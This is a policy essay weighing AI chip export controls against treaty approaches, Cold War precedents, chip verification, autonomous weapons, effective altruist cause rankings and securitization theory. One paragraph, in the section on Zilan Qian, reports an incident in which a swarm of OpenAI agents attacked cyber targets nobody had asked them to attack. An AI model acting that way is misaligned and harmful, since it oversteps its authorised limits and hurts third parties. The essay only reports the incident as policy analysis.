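Compliance is much easier to check when the other side consents to inspection. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, but it was useful only because the Soviet Union had agreed to let inspectors near its missiles. American officials enforcing the chip controls have to find smugglers who are hiding from them, which is one reason estimates of smuggling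 vary so widely.

A supporter of the controls could reply that results matter more than consent, because China can't train a dangerous model on chips it doesn't have, whereas an unsigned treaty prevents nothing. That is a fair point about the next few years. Over a longer period, though, denying a country chips gives it a strong incentive to get around the controls, while agreeing to a limit would give it some reason to comply.

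### CoCom

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies created in 1949. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares the two. CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technologies, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. They never formalized CoCom in a treaty, because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

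Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, on a history of export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes the Cold War policy as a search for "lead-times" over the Soviet Union. That aim was much the same as Amodei's "buffer".

CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union somewhat. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and was therefore judging his own program, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterward, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it bought, copied or stole. Chinese companies are much better at using such technology, so the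 same controls would probably delay China less.

CoCom's restrictions also tended to grow. An influential Pentagon report of 1976 argued that the United States should control the know-how for making products, not just the products. It even called for controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, since they would help Soviet society get used to advanced technology. The chip controls have expanded in a similar way, from chips and machines to foreign subsidiaries and rented data centers. Such growth is hard to avoid when the test is whether something might help a rival, because almost any advanced industry helps an army. A treaty is harder to expand, because its negotiators have to name what they are limiting and the other side will resist any addition.

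CoCom's embargo restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union without preventing arms control. In 1987 American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken the embargo by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. Soviet submarines had meanwhile acquired quieter propellers that made them harder to track. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, but it did not change the embargo. CoCom closed in 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed. Moscow had not met any condition for ending it, and the chip controls likewise set no condition for China to meet.

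CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and names no country as a target. Its members share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to export. Russia has obstructed updates to the list, and China is not a member. Wassenaar is more consensual than CoCom was, but it restricts much less.

### The nuclear bargain and its critics

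Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, and every other member promised never to acquire one. In return, the others were promised that they would have access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and that the five would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Countries that only buy nuclear technology have no vote in it.

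The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained about this for decades at the NPT's review conferences. Its members say that suppliers place undue restrictions on technology the treaty promised them, under rules the suppliers wrote among themselves. They also point out that the five nuclear powers still have their weapons. India went further, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, called the whole system "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later, the suppliers exempted India from their inspection rule, so it could buy reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons, even though it had refused to sign the treaty.

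The suppliers can reasonably answer that Iraq and North Korea both joined the NPT and worked on nuclear weapons anyway, so a signature plus inspections was not always enough. Suppliers may therefore need to back up a treaty by withholding some technology. But the non-aligned states accepted the NPT as an exchange, and they have reason to object when one side enforces the other's obligations more strictly than it meets its own.

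Critics of the chip controls make a similar complaint. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington soon dropped, gave close allies easy access to advanced chips and set quotas for most other countries, without committing the United States to any restraint. Gupta and Reddie (2026) call this approach "security-through-scarcity" in *The LLM Mirage* and argue that it amounts to enforced underdevelopment for poorer countries, because they end up renting AI from rich ones. In China, Xiao warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that technology barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide.

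The host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* suggests that the NPT might become a model for talks on AI safety within two or three years. China already builds advanced AI, so it would presumably insist on being one of the powers allowed to keep it. An NPT for AI might then be a bargain in which the United States and China together restrict everyone else, and non-aligned countries would have a stronger complaint than before.

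### Zilan Qian and the word "safety"

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* is a reply to Zilan Qian's "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to the reply, Qian described American researchers who told Chinese people about their export control work and assumed their listeners would approve or even help. Qian answered with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

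The reply reconstructs the researchers' reasoning as an argument that everyone should want export controls, because everyone wants to avoid extinction, the spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely, and export controls slow that spread. This argument leaves out who gets to keep the technology, which people may disagree about even if they agree that it is safer in few hands than in many.

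The reply defends the controls as safety work with an analogy to nuclear weapons. In its ranking, the best policy is to prevent their spread while cooperating on matters such as reactor safety, the second best is to prevent their spread without cooperating, and the worst is to cooperate without preventing their spread. The reply adds that different organizations can handle prevention and cooperation. RAND can work on export controls while METR, which evaluates AI models, or Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, talks to Chinese developers. Some of that cooperation has succeeded while the controls were in force.

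The ranking is reasonable, but the nuclear comparison leaves out that most countries without nuclear weapons agreed to go without them in exchange for promises. China has made no comparable agreement. The reply also makes a large concession, that stopping Chinese companies from building frontier models hinders cooperation for little benefit, since current models seem well below the danger level. It favors banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power, with some monitoring. In November 2026 the Commerce Department instead restricted renting as well.

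The concession looks weaker now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. The incident supports the view that frontier models are dangerous, but it happened at an American company, and no control on exports to China would have prevented it.

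The dispute between Qian and the reply is partly over what "safety" means. Chip controls may qualify if it covers anything that lowers the chance of catastrophe, but they don't if it means rules that a Chinese researcher and an American one could both endorse.

### Could the United States trade the controls for an agreement?

Many supporters see the controls as leverage in negotiations. They argue that China will accept a mutual slowdown only if the alternative is a race it is losing. Countries disarm as part of a treaty rather than before one, and in their view lifting the controls before negotiations would give away the main thing the United States could offer.

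The Cold War has examples of weapons succeeding and failing as bargaining chips. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station new American missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. Deployment began in 1983, and the INF Treaty later removed both the American missiles and the Soviet ones. A decade before the NATO announcement, some American officials had defended missiles with several independently aimed warheads as something to trade away, but the United States never traded them. The Soviet Union built its own, and both sides' land-based missiles became more tempting targets for a first strike.

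The missiles in Europe were useful in bargaining because Moscow wanted them gone, NATO had said what it wanted in return, and the United States was willing to carry out its side of a deal. Each side could also check that the other had complied. Chip controls meet most of these conditions less well.

China certainly wanted the chip export controls lifted at first. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they are losing their value because smuggling is widespread, Chinese developers have learned to do more with less computing power, and much of AI's benefit comes from using smaller models. The article is about keeping an American lead, but its reasoning also applies to treaties: a government won't concede much to remove an obstacle that it expects to get around. China's reluctance to order Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that the controls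 are losing their value.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, under each of two American policies.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and rentals | 17 times | 5 times |
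| A looser policy, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

Moving from the strict policy to the looser one would improve China's relative position by a factor of 3.4 (17 ÷ 5) if its factories struggle, but only about 1.7 (5 ÷ 3) if they do well. An American offer to relax the controls would therefore be worth about twice as much to China if its factories struggle. The controls encourage Beijing's push for self-reliance, which makes such an offer less valuable.

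**Is the United States willing to give up export controls?** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they can't serve as a bargaining chip. According to Rhodium Group, American hawks are reluctant to trade the controls away because they think the United States can safely slow down only if China slows down too.

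This is a problem for the bargaining argument. If the controls are decisive, they look too valuable to trade, and if they hardly work, China has no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. A deal could still make sense for both sides if China promised to limit what it builds. The United States would then need fewer limits on what China can buy, but only if it could verify that China was keeping its promise.

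The United States has already traded away some chip controls, but not for limits on China's AI. In 2025, American officials linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China to its supply of rare earth magnets. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that negotiating over controls in trade deals puts their credibility at risk. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder why they should accept limits on AI to get chips when Washington has already traded chips for magnets.

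Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get one that binds both countries. This is much closer to NATO's 1979 decision to plan missile deployments while offering arms control talks than to keeping the controls in place indefinitely.

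The United States has tightened and loosened the controls so often that any promise to lift them would sound temporary to China. Some opponents argue that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but the two countries lack trust, so adding pressure makes a deal less likely. Supporters answer that the controls have already damaged relations and that lifting them would not undo the damage. Both can be partly right, because lifting a restriction usually restores some of the lost trust but rarely all of it.

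China may soon have export controls of its own to bargain with. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, including chips and large language models. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), most of these exports could continue with few restrictions. Two countries that deny each other technology have not made an agreement, but each could offer to lift its restrictions if the other did the same.

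### Using chips to check a treaty

If the two governments agreed to limit the size of the models they train, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were used for. The tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act would help show where chips were, but only American chips abroad.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI chips are being used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's records of its training runs, so a large run missing from the records would probably show up. They would also track chips from the factory onward to make sure nobody was building up a secret stock, which is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. *How could the US and China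 verifiably slow AI?*, a blogger's explainer (josefely, 2026), covers methods that one country could use alone and methods that need both to cooperate.

The same tracking device could be used to deny chips to a rival or to support arms control. Under the Chip Security Act, Americans would learn where exported chips were. Under a treaty, China would also have to learn where chips in Virginia and Texas were, and both sides would have to believe the information, which won't be easy. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20.

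Denial also makes chips harder to count, because smuggled chips don't leave the record that Nvidia's open sales do. The middle estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is nearly 70 times the number that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. With that much uncertainty, inspectors could not rule out a secret project. But controls on chipmaking machines keep production concentrated in a few factories, which would help inspectors.

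A deeper problem, according to Fujimoto and Benz, is that no test of an AI system is comparable to a neutron detector, which measures something physical that both sides' experts accept as proof. Counting chips avoids this problem because chips are physical too. But as developers learn to get more from each chip, a limit that was safe in one year may be too loose in the next. Amodei would rely partly on outside evaluators who work inside each AI company and see what its employees see. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. American companies might accept evaluators from an American organization, but they would probably be less willing to accept Chinese ones.

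### Drones and cheap chips

Even a perfectly verified limit on frontier computing power would do little to restrict autonomous weapons. Gupta and Reddie, both at Berkeley, report that Ukraine's military uses AI models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 chip.

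Under the Commerce Department's formula, an H200 scores 15,824, so a device with a fourteenth of its computing power scores about 1,130, below even the lowest threshold of 1,600. China's military could equip a whole fleet of drones with such devices without any of them reaching the thresholds for advanced chips.

Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. That task depends on having the right pictures, which chip controls don't affect. Gupta and Reddie call the belief that danger rises with the computing power used in training the "LLM mirage", after large language models.

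They argue that computing power is an unstable substitute for deciding what counts as a weapon and testing for it, not that it is irrelevant. Frontier models also have military uses, as in the Maven targeting system, and can help engineers write the software for small models. The controls may therefore have some effect on how an army plans its attacks but almost none on whether a drone can recognize a tank.

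Gupta and Reddie would base the rules on effects, an approach they take from the laws of war. Independent evaluators would test what AI systems can do, such as how reliably a system identifies targets in poor conditions, and the government would adjust its export thresholds to match. They admit that developers could train their systems to pass such tests, that whoever has access to the testing facilities would gain an advantage, and that a focus on national security could draw attention away from harm to civilians.

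If the tests in Gupta and Reddie's plan showed that a Jetson was enough for a deadly weapon, the government would have to restrict a device that companies put in delivery robots and farm machines. Too many people have good reasons to buy one for restrictions to work well. Gupta and Reddie want the United States to keep advancing the frontier and to aim its controls better, not to disarm.

The treaty that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want would avoid the hardware problem, because its rules concern what a weapon attacks, where, and for how long. Compliance would still be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

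## Why do effective altruists rank autonomous weapons below AGI?

Chip controls barely affect a drone that runs on a cheap processor, so anyone worried about autonomous weapons has to address the weapons directly. Effective altruists have put much more money into reducing the dangers of AGI than into this work. They argue that an extra dollar or person does more good on AGI, usually without claiming that the weapons are harmless, and they have a method for making such comparisons.

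### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on their careers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which credits Coefficient Giving with the original version, divides the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- *Scale* is how much better the world would be without the problem.
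- *Tractability*, or "solvability", is the share of the problem that would go away if people doubled what they spend on it.
- *Neglectedness* is how much an extra dollar adds, in percentage terms, to what people already spend.

The three multiply together:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in spending) × (% increase in spending ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

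The shared terms cancel, so the product is the good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a $1 million field but adds only 0.1 percent to the budget of a $1 billion field.

80,000 Hours warns that a problem's ranking depends on how people define it. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of that field. A campaign against one type of drone might likewise look more pressing than "military AI" as a whole.

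### A worked comparison

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The $1 billion is close to a published estimate of spending on AI safety, but the death tolls, probabilities, tractability and spending on autonomous weapons are invented.

| | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control over AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without further work | 10 million | 400 million (a 5% chance of killing 8 billion) |
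| Share prevented by doubling spending | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Current yearly spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Deaths prevented per extra $1 million | 1,000 | 400 |

AGI is 40 times larger in scale but already has 100 times as much funding, so autonomous weapons score 2.5 times higher. An effective altruist could reverse this result by changing either of two assumptions.

The ranking depends partly on the probability of extinction. If only people alive today count, AGI ranks above autonomous weapons once its chance of killing everyone passes 12.5 percent. 80,000 Hours' guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent or more. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has put the chance of extinction from AI within 30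 years at 10 to 20 percent. These estimates fall on both sides of 12.5 percent.

The other assumption concerns how much future people count. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the second is only about 1 percent worse. But it also prevents every later generation from existing, so someone who cares about those generations thinks it is far worse.

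The next table uses the same invented figures to show deaths prevented per extra $1 million spent on AGI. In the right-hand column, extinction counts as 100 times worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

| Chance of extinction from AGI | Present people only | With future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 800 |
| 1% | 80 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 160,000 |

Keeping autonomous weapons at 1,000 throughout assumes that they could never contribute to extinction. If they instead add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of extinction by making nuclear war more likely, and future people count for so much that only extinction matters, then a 5 percent risk from AGI is 500 times as large. AGI has 100 times as much funding, so its risk per dollar is only five times as large. If autonomous weapons added 1 in 2,000, the two would tie. People who care most about the distant future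 can therefore still rank autonomous weapons highly if they think the weapons make a civilization-ending war noticeably more likely.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours now ranks loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as its top three problems, nearly tied, with great power war in the next group. Autonomous weapons have no entry of their own on the list. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* treats bioweapons as the greatest concern and mentions autonomous weapons only in passing, as something hackers might gain access to.

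Autonomous weapons do come up under other headings. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added concentration of power near the top of the list, and that entry covers the danger that one person could control an army of machines. Amodei has a similar worry that too few people would control such weapons. 80,000 Hours also estimates a one in three chance of a great power war before 2050, and autonomous weapons might affect those odds.

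80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in some ways. It thinks risks from AI would plausibly stay near the top even if future people did not count, provided that AGI is transformative and arrives by about 2030. Someone who rejected that forecast, and who did not share 80,000 Hours' concern for future generations and animals, might put global health first, so autonomous weapons would still have to compete for priority with problems such as malaria.

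### Aguirre's case and its critics

The best-known attempt to persuade effective altruists on this issue is Anthony Aguirre's 2020 post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons. His post makes three arguments.

He calls governing autonomous weapons a rehearsal for governing AGI. Both involve secrecy, rival governments and systems that may behave unpredictably. Institutions that could limit AGI will take time to build, and agreeing to limit an unpopular weapon would give states practice.

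Aguirre also thinks some of these weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. He imagines small drones that hunt people and cost $100 each, often called "slaughterbots". If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400. A swarm able to kill 100,000 people would then cost $40 million and might fit in a shipping container.

The third argument, about escalation, matters most to the ranking. Suppose replacing soldiers with robots would save 50,000 soldiers in a war that could grow into a nuclear war that kills a billion people. If using robots raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000, it causes more expected deaths than it prevents. Aguirre thinks robots are likely to raise that chance, because machines built to outwit each other would be hard to predict and would act too fast for people to step in.

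A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the swarm scenario because a $100 drone flies only about 100 meters, most people in a city are indoors at any moment, and producing hundreds of thousands of armed drones would take a serious industrial effort. The commenter also estimated that if automation cut deaths in wars between or within states by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades, but conceded that the effect on nuclear war mattered more than these direct effects. The main disagreement was over whether that effect was harmful, since leaders may have less reason to retaliate after a clash that destroys robots than after one that kills soldiers.

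Kyle Bogosian, who identified as a soldier in a forum post opposing the campaign, objected to the claim that safer soldiers would mean more wars. By that logic, Bogosian wrote, armies should also give up body armor and medics. This is a good reply to the argument about political willingness to fight, but it doesn't answer the one about speed.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's post wrote that the Future of Life Institute had not shown that more legislation in this area would work or do more good than harm. A later forum assessment, *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, rated bioweapons and autonomous cyberweapons as more worrying than drones, which face "significant hardware constraints".

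The war in Ukraine has weakened the hardware objection. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, and cites early reports of a model that locks onto soldiers' faces before firing. But the military analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that people still piloted most of Ukraine's drones remotely and that the drones did not work together. The coordinated swarm in Aguirre's scenario does not yet exist. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

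### Who has funded what

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Christian Ruhl (2022) of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, found that "killer robots" received more media attention and funding than the other dangers of military AI, such as false alarms, hasty decisions and nuclear instability. By the effective altruists' own method, work on war between great powers is therefore the more neglected part of the field.

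The sums are small by the standards of AI safety, whose main funder gave an estimated $400 million in 2025. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial diplomacy between the United States and its rivals gets $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists. These dated grants give an idea of the scale:

| Date | Funder or adviser | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Founders Pledge (adviser) | Pacific Forum's US–China nuclear dialogues | $200,000 |
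| January 2024 | Founders Pledge (adviser) | Carnegie Endowment's project "Averting Armageddon" | $2,504,000 |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | General support for the Centre for the Governance of AI | $2,995,207 |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge | Pacific Forum's US–China–Russia dialogue | $250,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Founders Pledge | Several projects on frontier AI | Over $1 million |

None of these grants funded a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and most of the dialogues cover much more than AI. A yearly total for work on autonomous weapons is hard to find, so the $10 million in the worked example could easily be several times too high or too low.

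80,000 Hours uses a figure of $1 billion a year for spending on AI alignment and control, which it describes as an upper estimate, accurate only to an order of magnitude. It cites a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 nontechnical researchers. If true spending is much lower, AGI is more neglected than the example assumes and would do better in the comparison.

### Why not pay for a ban?

Founders Pledge's summary of Ruhl's work, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, advises donors not to focus on a legally binding ban, which it calls "not the most tractable solution". It recommends working with the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every state.

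In the forum discussion of his report, Ruhl said one reason was that diplomats have spent years on the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. He was also unsure that the cluster munitions treaty was a good precedent, because armies have much more use for autonomous weapons than for cluster munitions. If a ban campaign were a tenth as tractable as the worked example assumes, that alone would drop autonomous weapons from 1,000 deaths prevented per extra $1 million to 100, below AGI's 400.

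Ruhl prefers *confidence-building measures*, steps that rivals take to make an unintended war less likely without giving up their weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes how states could notify each other about AI-enabled systems and share information on them. Rivals can accept such steps because neither side wants a war by mistake.

Scharre's interview with 80,000 Hours explains why these funders care so much about nuclear weapons. He fears that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices swing sharply, but nobody can impose a similar pause on two armies. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors that the system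 was malfunctioning. An automated system in his place might have passed on the alarm.

Supporters of this approach can cite the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which followed US–China dialogues on AI funded by Founders Pledge. This is limited evidence, because officials may have reached the understanding without the dialogues, and it didn't require either country to give up anything it was known to be planning. But even a small reduction in the risk of nuclear war could be worth far more than the dialogues cost.

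Most people now at risk from autonomous weapons would gain little from such measures. The United States and China could notify each other of every new system and still use or export drones that find and attack people.

### Ranking problems while people are dying

Advocates of a treaty often start by pointing out that autonomous weapons are already a danger. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell notes that armed forces are already using them in some conflicts. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) adds that the weapons' dangers depend on fewer assumptions about future technology than those of AGI, yet have received less attention. On this view, protecting people from weapons that are killing them now should not wait for estimates of the risk from AGI, which nobody has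 built.

Effective altruists answer that other problems are urgent too. About 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage, according to 80,000 Hours, and some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. A donor who cared only about present deaths would have a strong reason to fund those charities before a treaty campaign.

That works against an argument based on the number of deaths, but Stop Killer Robots also objects to a machine choosing a person to kill, however many people die. The method can include this objection, since 80,000 Hours tells readers with different values to define scale differently. In practice it measures scale mostly by lives, health, income and the risk of extinction, so the objection tends to count for nothing unless someone adds it.

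Aguirre's argument about precedent fits the method more easily, because the method counts benefits to other problems toward scale. In the worked example, an agreement on autonomous weapons that reduced the risk from AGI by one-fortieth would prevent another 10 million expected deaths and double the value of solving the weapons problem. Skeptics on the forum asked whether the landmine ban had taught anything useful about AGI. Aguirre thought the treaty banning biological weapons was a better comparison. The precedent would be most valuable if the countries likely to build AGI joined the agreement, and their resistance is largely why Ruhl's approach looks more practical.

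Disarmament campaigners see that resistance as partly a procedural problem. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* urges governments to leave the stalled talks and negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. This would make a treaty easier to get, but the main military powers might not sign it. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* instead calls on states to move past a "ban or bust" mentality.

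Past neglect can also lead to further neglect. 80,000 Hours says its assessments draw mainly on researchers and advisers in effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and names Coefficient Giving as an example. If donors in turn rely on 80,000 Hours, a problem that a few people dismissed years ago may stay unfunded without anyone re-examining it.

80,000 Hours replies that its list is advice about where the next person should go, given what everyone else is doing, and that it would change the list if enough people followed it. It also says that the right opportunity can matter more than a problem's rank. A lawyer with ten years' experience of weapons treaties would probably do more good by staying in that field than by retraining in AI alignment. This answers the worry about people better than the one about money. A campaign also needs donors, and the report that Founders Pledge commissioned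 on autonomous weapons advised its donors to fund something other than a ban.

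## What do anti-militarists object to in AI race talk?

Anti-militarists, who object to military power itself, say that describing AI as a race against China enriches companies, presents one country's advantage as everyone's safety, makes military AI look inevitable and obscures the harm it already does to people. Some critics who make these objections are not anti-militarists and accept that armies will use AI.

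### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of *securitization*, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and people in power then set aside the ordinary rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Governments treat these as a fact of life, but since 2001 they have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

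In this theory, the *referent object* is the thing supposedly in danger, such as a state, an economy or an animal species. A speech that declares a threat is only a "securitizing move", and it succeeds when the people who matter, such as voters or generals, accept both the threat and the exceptional measures. The theory is about what people can do once they call something a threat, so it can apply to real threats as well as imaginary ones. Its founders generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can disagree without seeming to endanger the country.

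### The AI Action Plan, step by step

The opening of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a good test of the theory because it is the best-known official account of the AI race.

| Step in the theory | In the plan's opening |
|---|---|
| Speaker | President Trump, in a quotation at the front, and the three senior officials who signed the introduction |
| Referent object | American "global dominance" in AI, and the prosperity and national security expected to follow from it |
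| Threat | "Global competitors" who "race to exploit" AI; the introduction does not name China |
| Audience | Federal agencies, Congress and the public |
| Measures | Remove rules that slow companies down, steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws, and review earlier investigations by the Federal Trade Commission |

This falls short of full securitization. The officials describe a prize that America might fail to win, but never say that losing would threaten the country's survival. Most of their measures are also ordinary politics, such as asking the public which regulations to cut. The audience had already rejected a bolder step before the plan appeared. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

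Race talk can therefore weaken regulation without a declared emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of American, European and Chinese policy, also finds that securitization theory better explains how AI gets onto the security agenda than what governments then do about it.

Other speakers fit the theory more closely. Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that the chief technology officer of Palantir told investors in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Some people who want to stop the race also fit the theory. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. Yudkowsky names a threat to survival and proposes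 an exceptional measure, so the only element of securitization missing is an audience that accepts them. Anyone who distrusts securitization in principle therefore has to distrust Yudkowsky's use of it too.

### Money and exemptions for companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has made the most detailed case that race talk serves business. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) gives examples of such talk from disputes that had little to do with AI. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer photographed notes advising him to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, when Congress was considering several antitrust bills, an industry lobby group published a paper arguing that they would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found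 that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by big technology companies. Meanwhile, China was enforcing its own antitrust rules against Alibaba and Tencent.

The AI Now Institute (2025) argues that companies later began using the race to win public support as well as to avoid rules. Data & Society (2026) says deregulation is the wrong thing to worry about. The American government is reducing the financial risk of building data centers, opening foreign markets and buying stakes in important firms. If that is the main problem, a law requiring safety tests would not address most of it.

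Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a different argument, which accepts that national security matters and asks whether dropping safety rules improves it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice". It depends on three assumptions:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.
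- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness.
- **The extra speed adds more to security than the lost rules did.** Abiri answers that dropping checks on, for example, orders for synthetic DNA would make biological weapons easier to build, whoever was ahead in AI.

The reply on biological weapons is the strongest because it holds even if America keeps its lead. The reply on environmental rules is weaker because a limit on factory emissions doesn't make a company fall behind in a race measured in months, but a required delay before releasing a model might.

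Abiri's title refers to a loop in which each country drops its rules because the other might do the same. The evidence from China is mixed. In 2023 the government removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

Companies' motives are a poor guide to whether a policy is good. AI Now criticizes firms for opposing regulation, while Lindsay points out that large firms can gain from supporting it, since rules are harder on small competitors. If either position can be taken as a sign of self-interest, a critic has to show what the particular rule would do.

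### One country's advantage as everyone's safety

Scholars who use securitization theory look at what a speaker wants to protect, and in race talk that is usually a state. A scholar at Yale Law School objects to this focus in *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a set of responses in Issues in Science and Technology to an essay on American export controls. The scholar argues that the controls are meant to provide safety by restricting who may use a technology, but don't address its harmful uses: "Guns are good as long as they are pointed at the other side."

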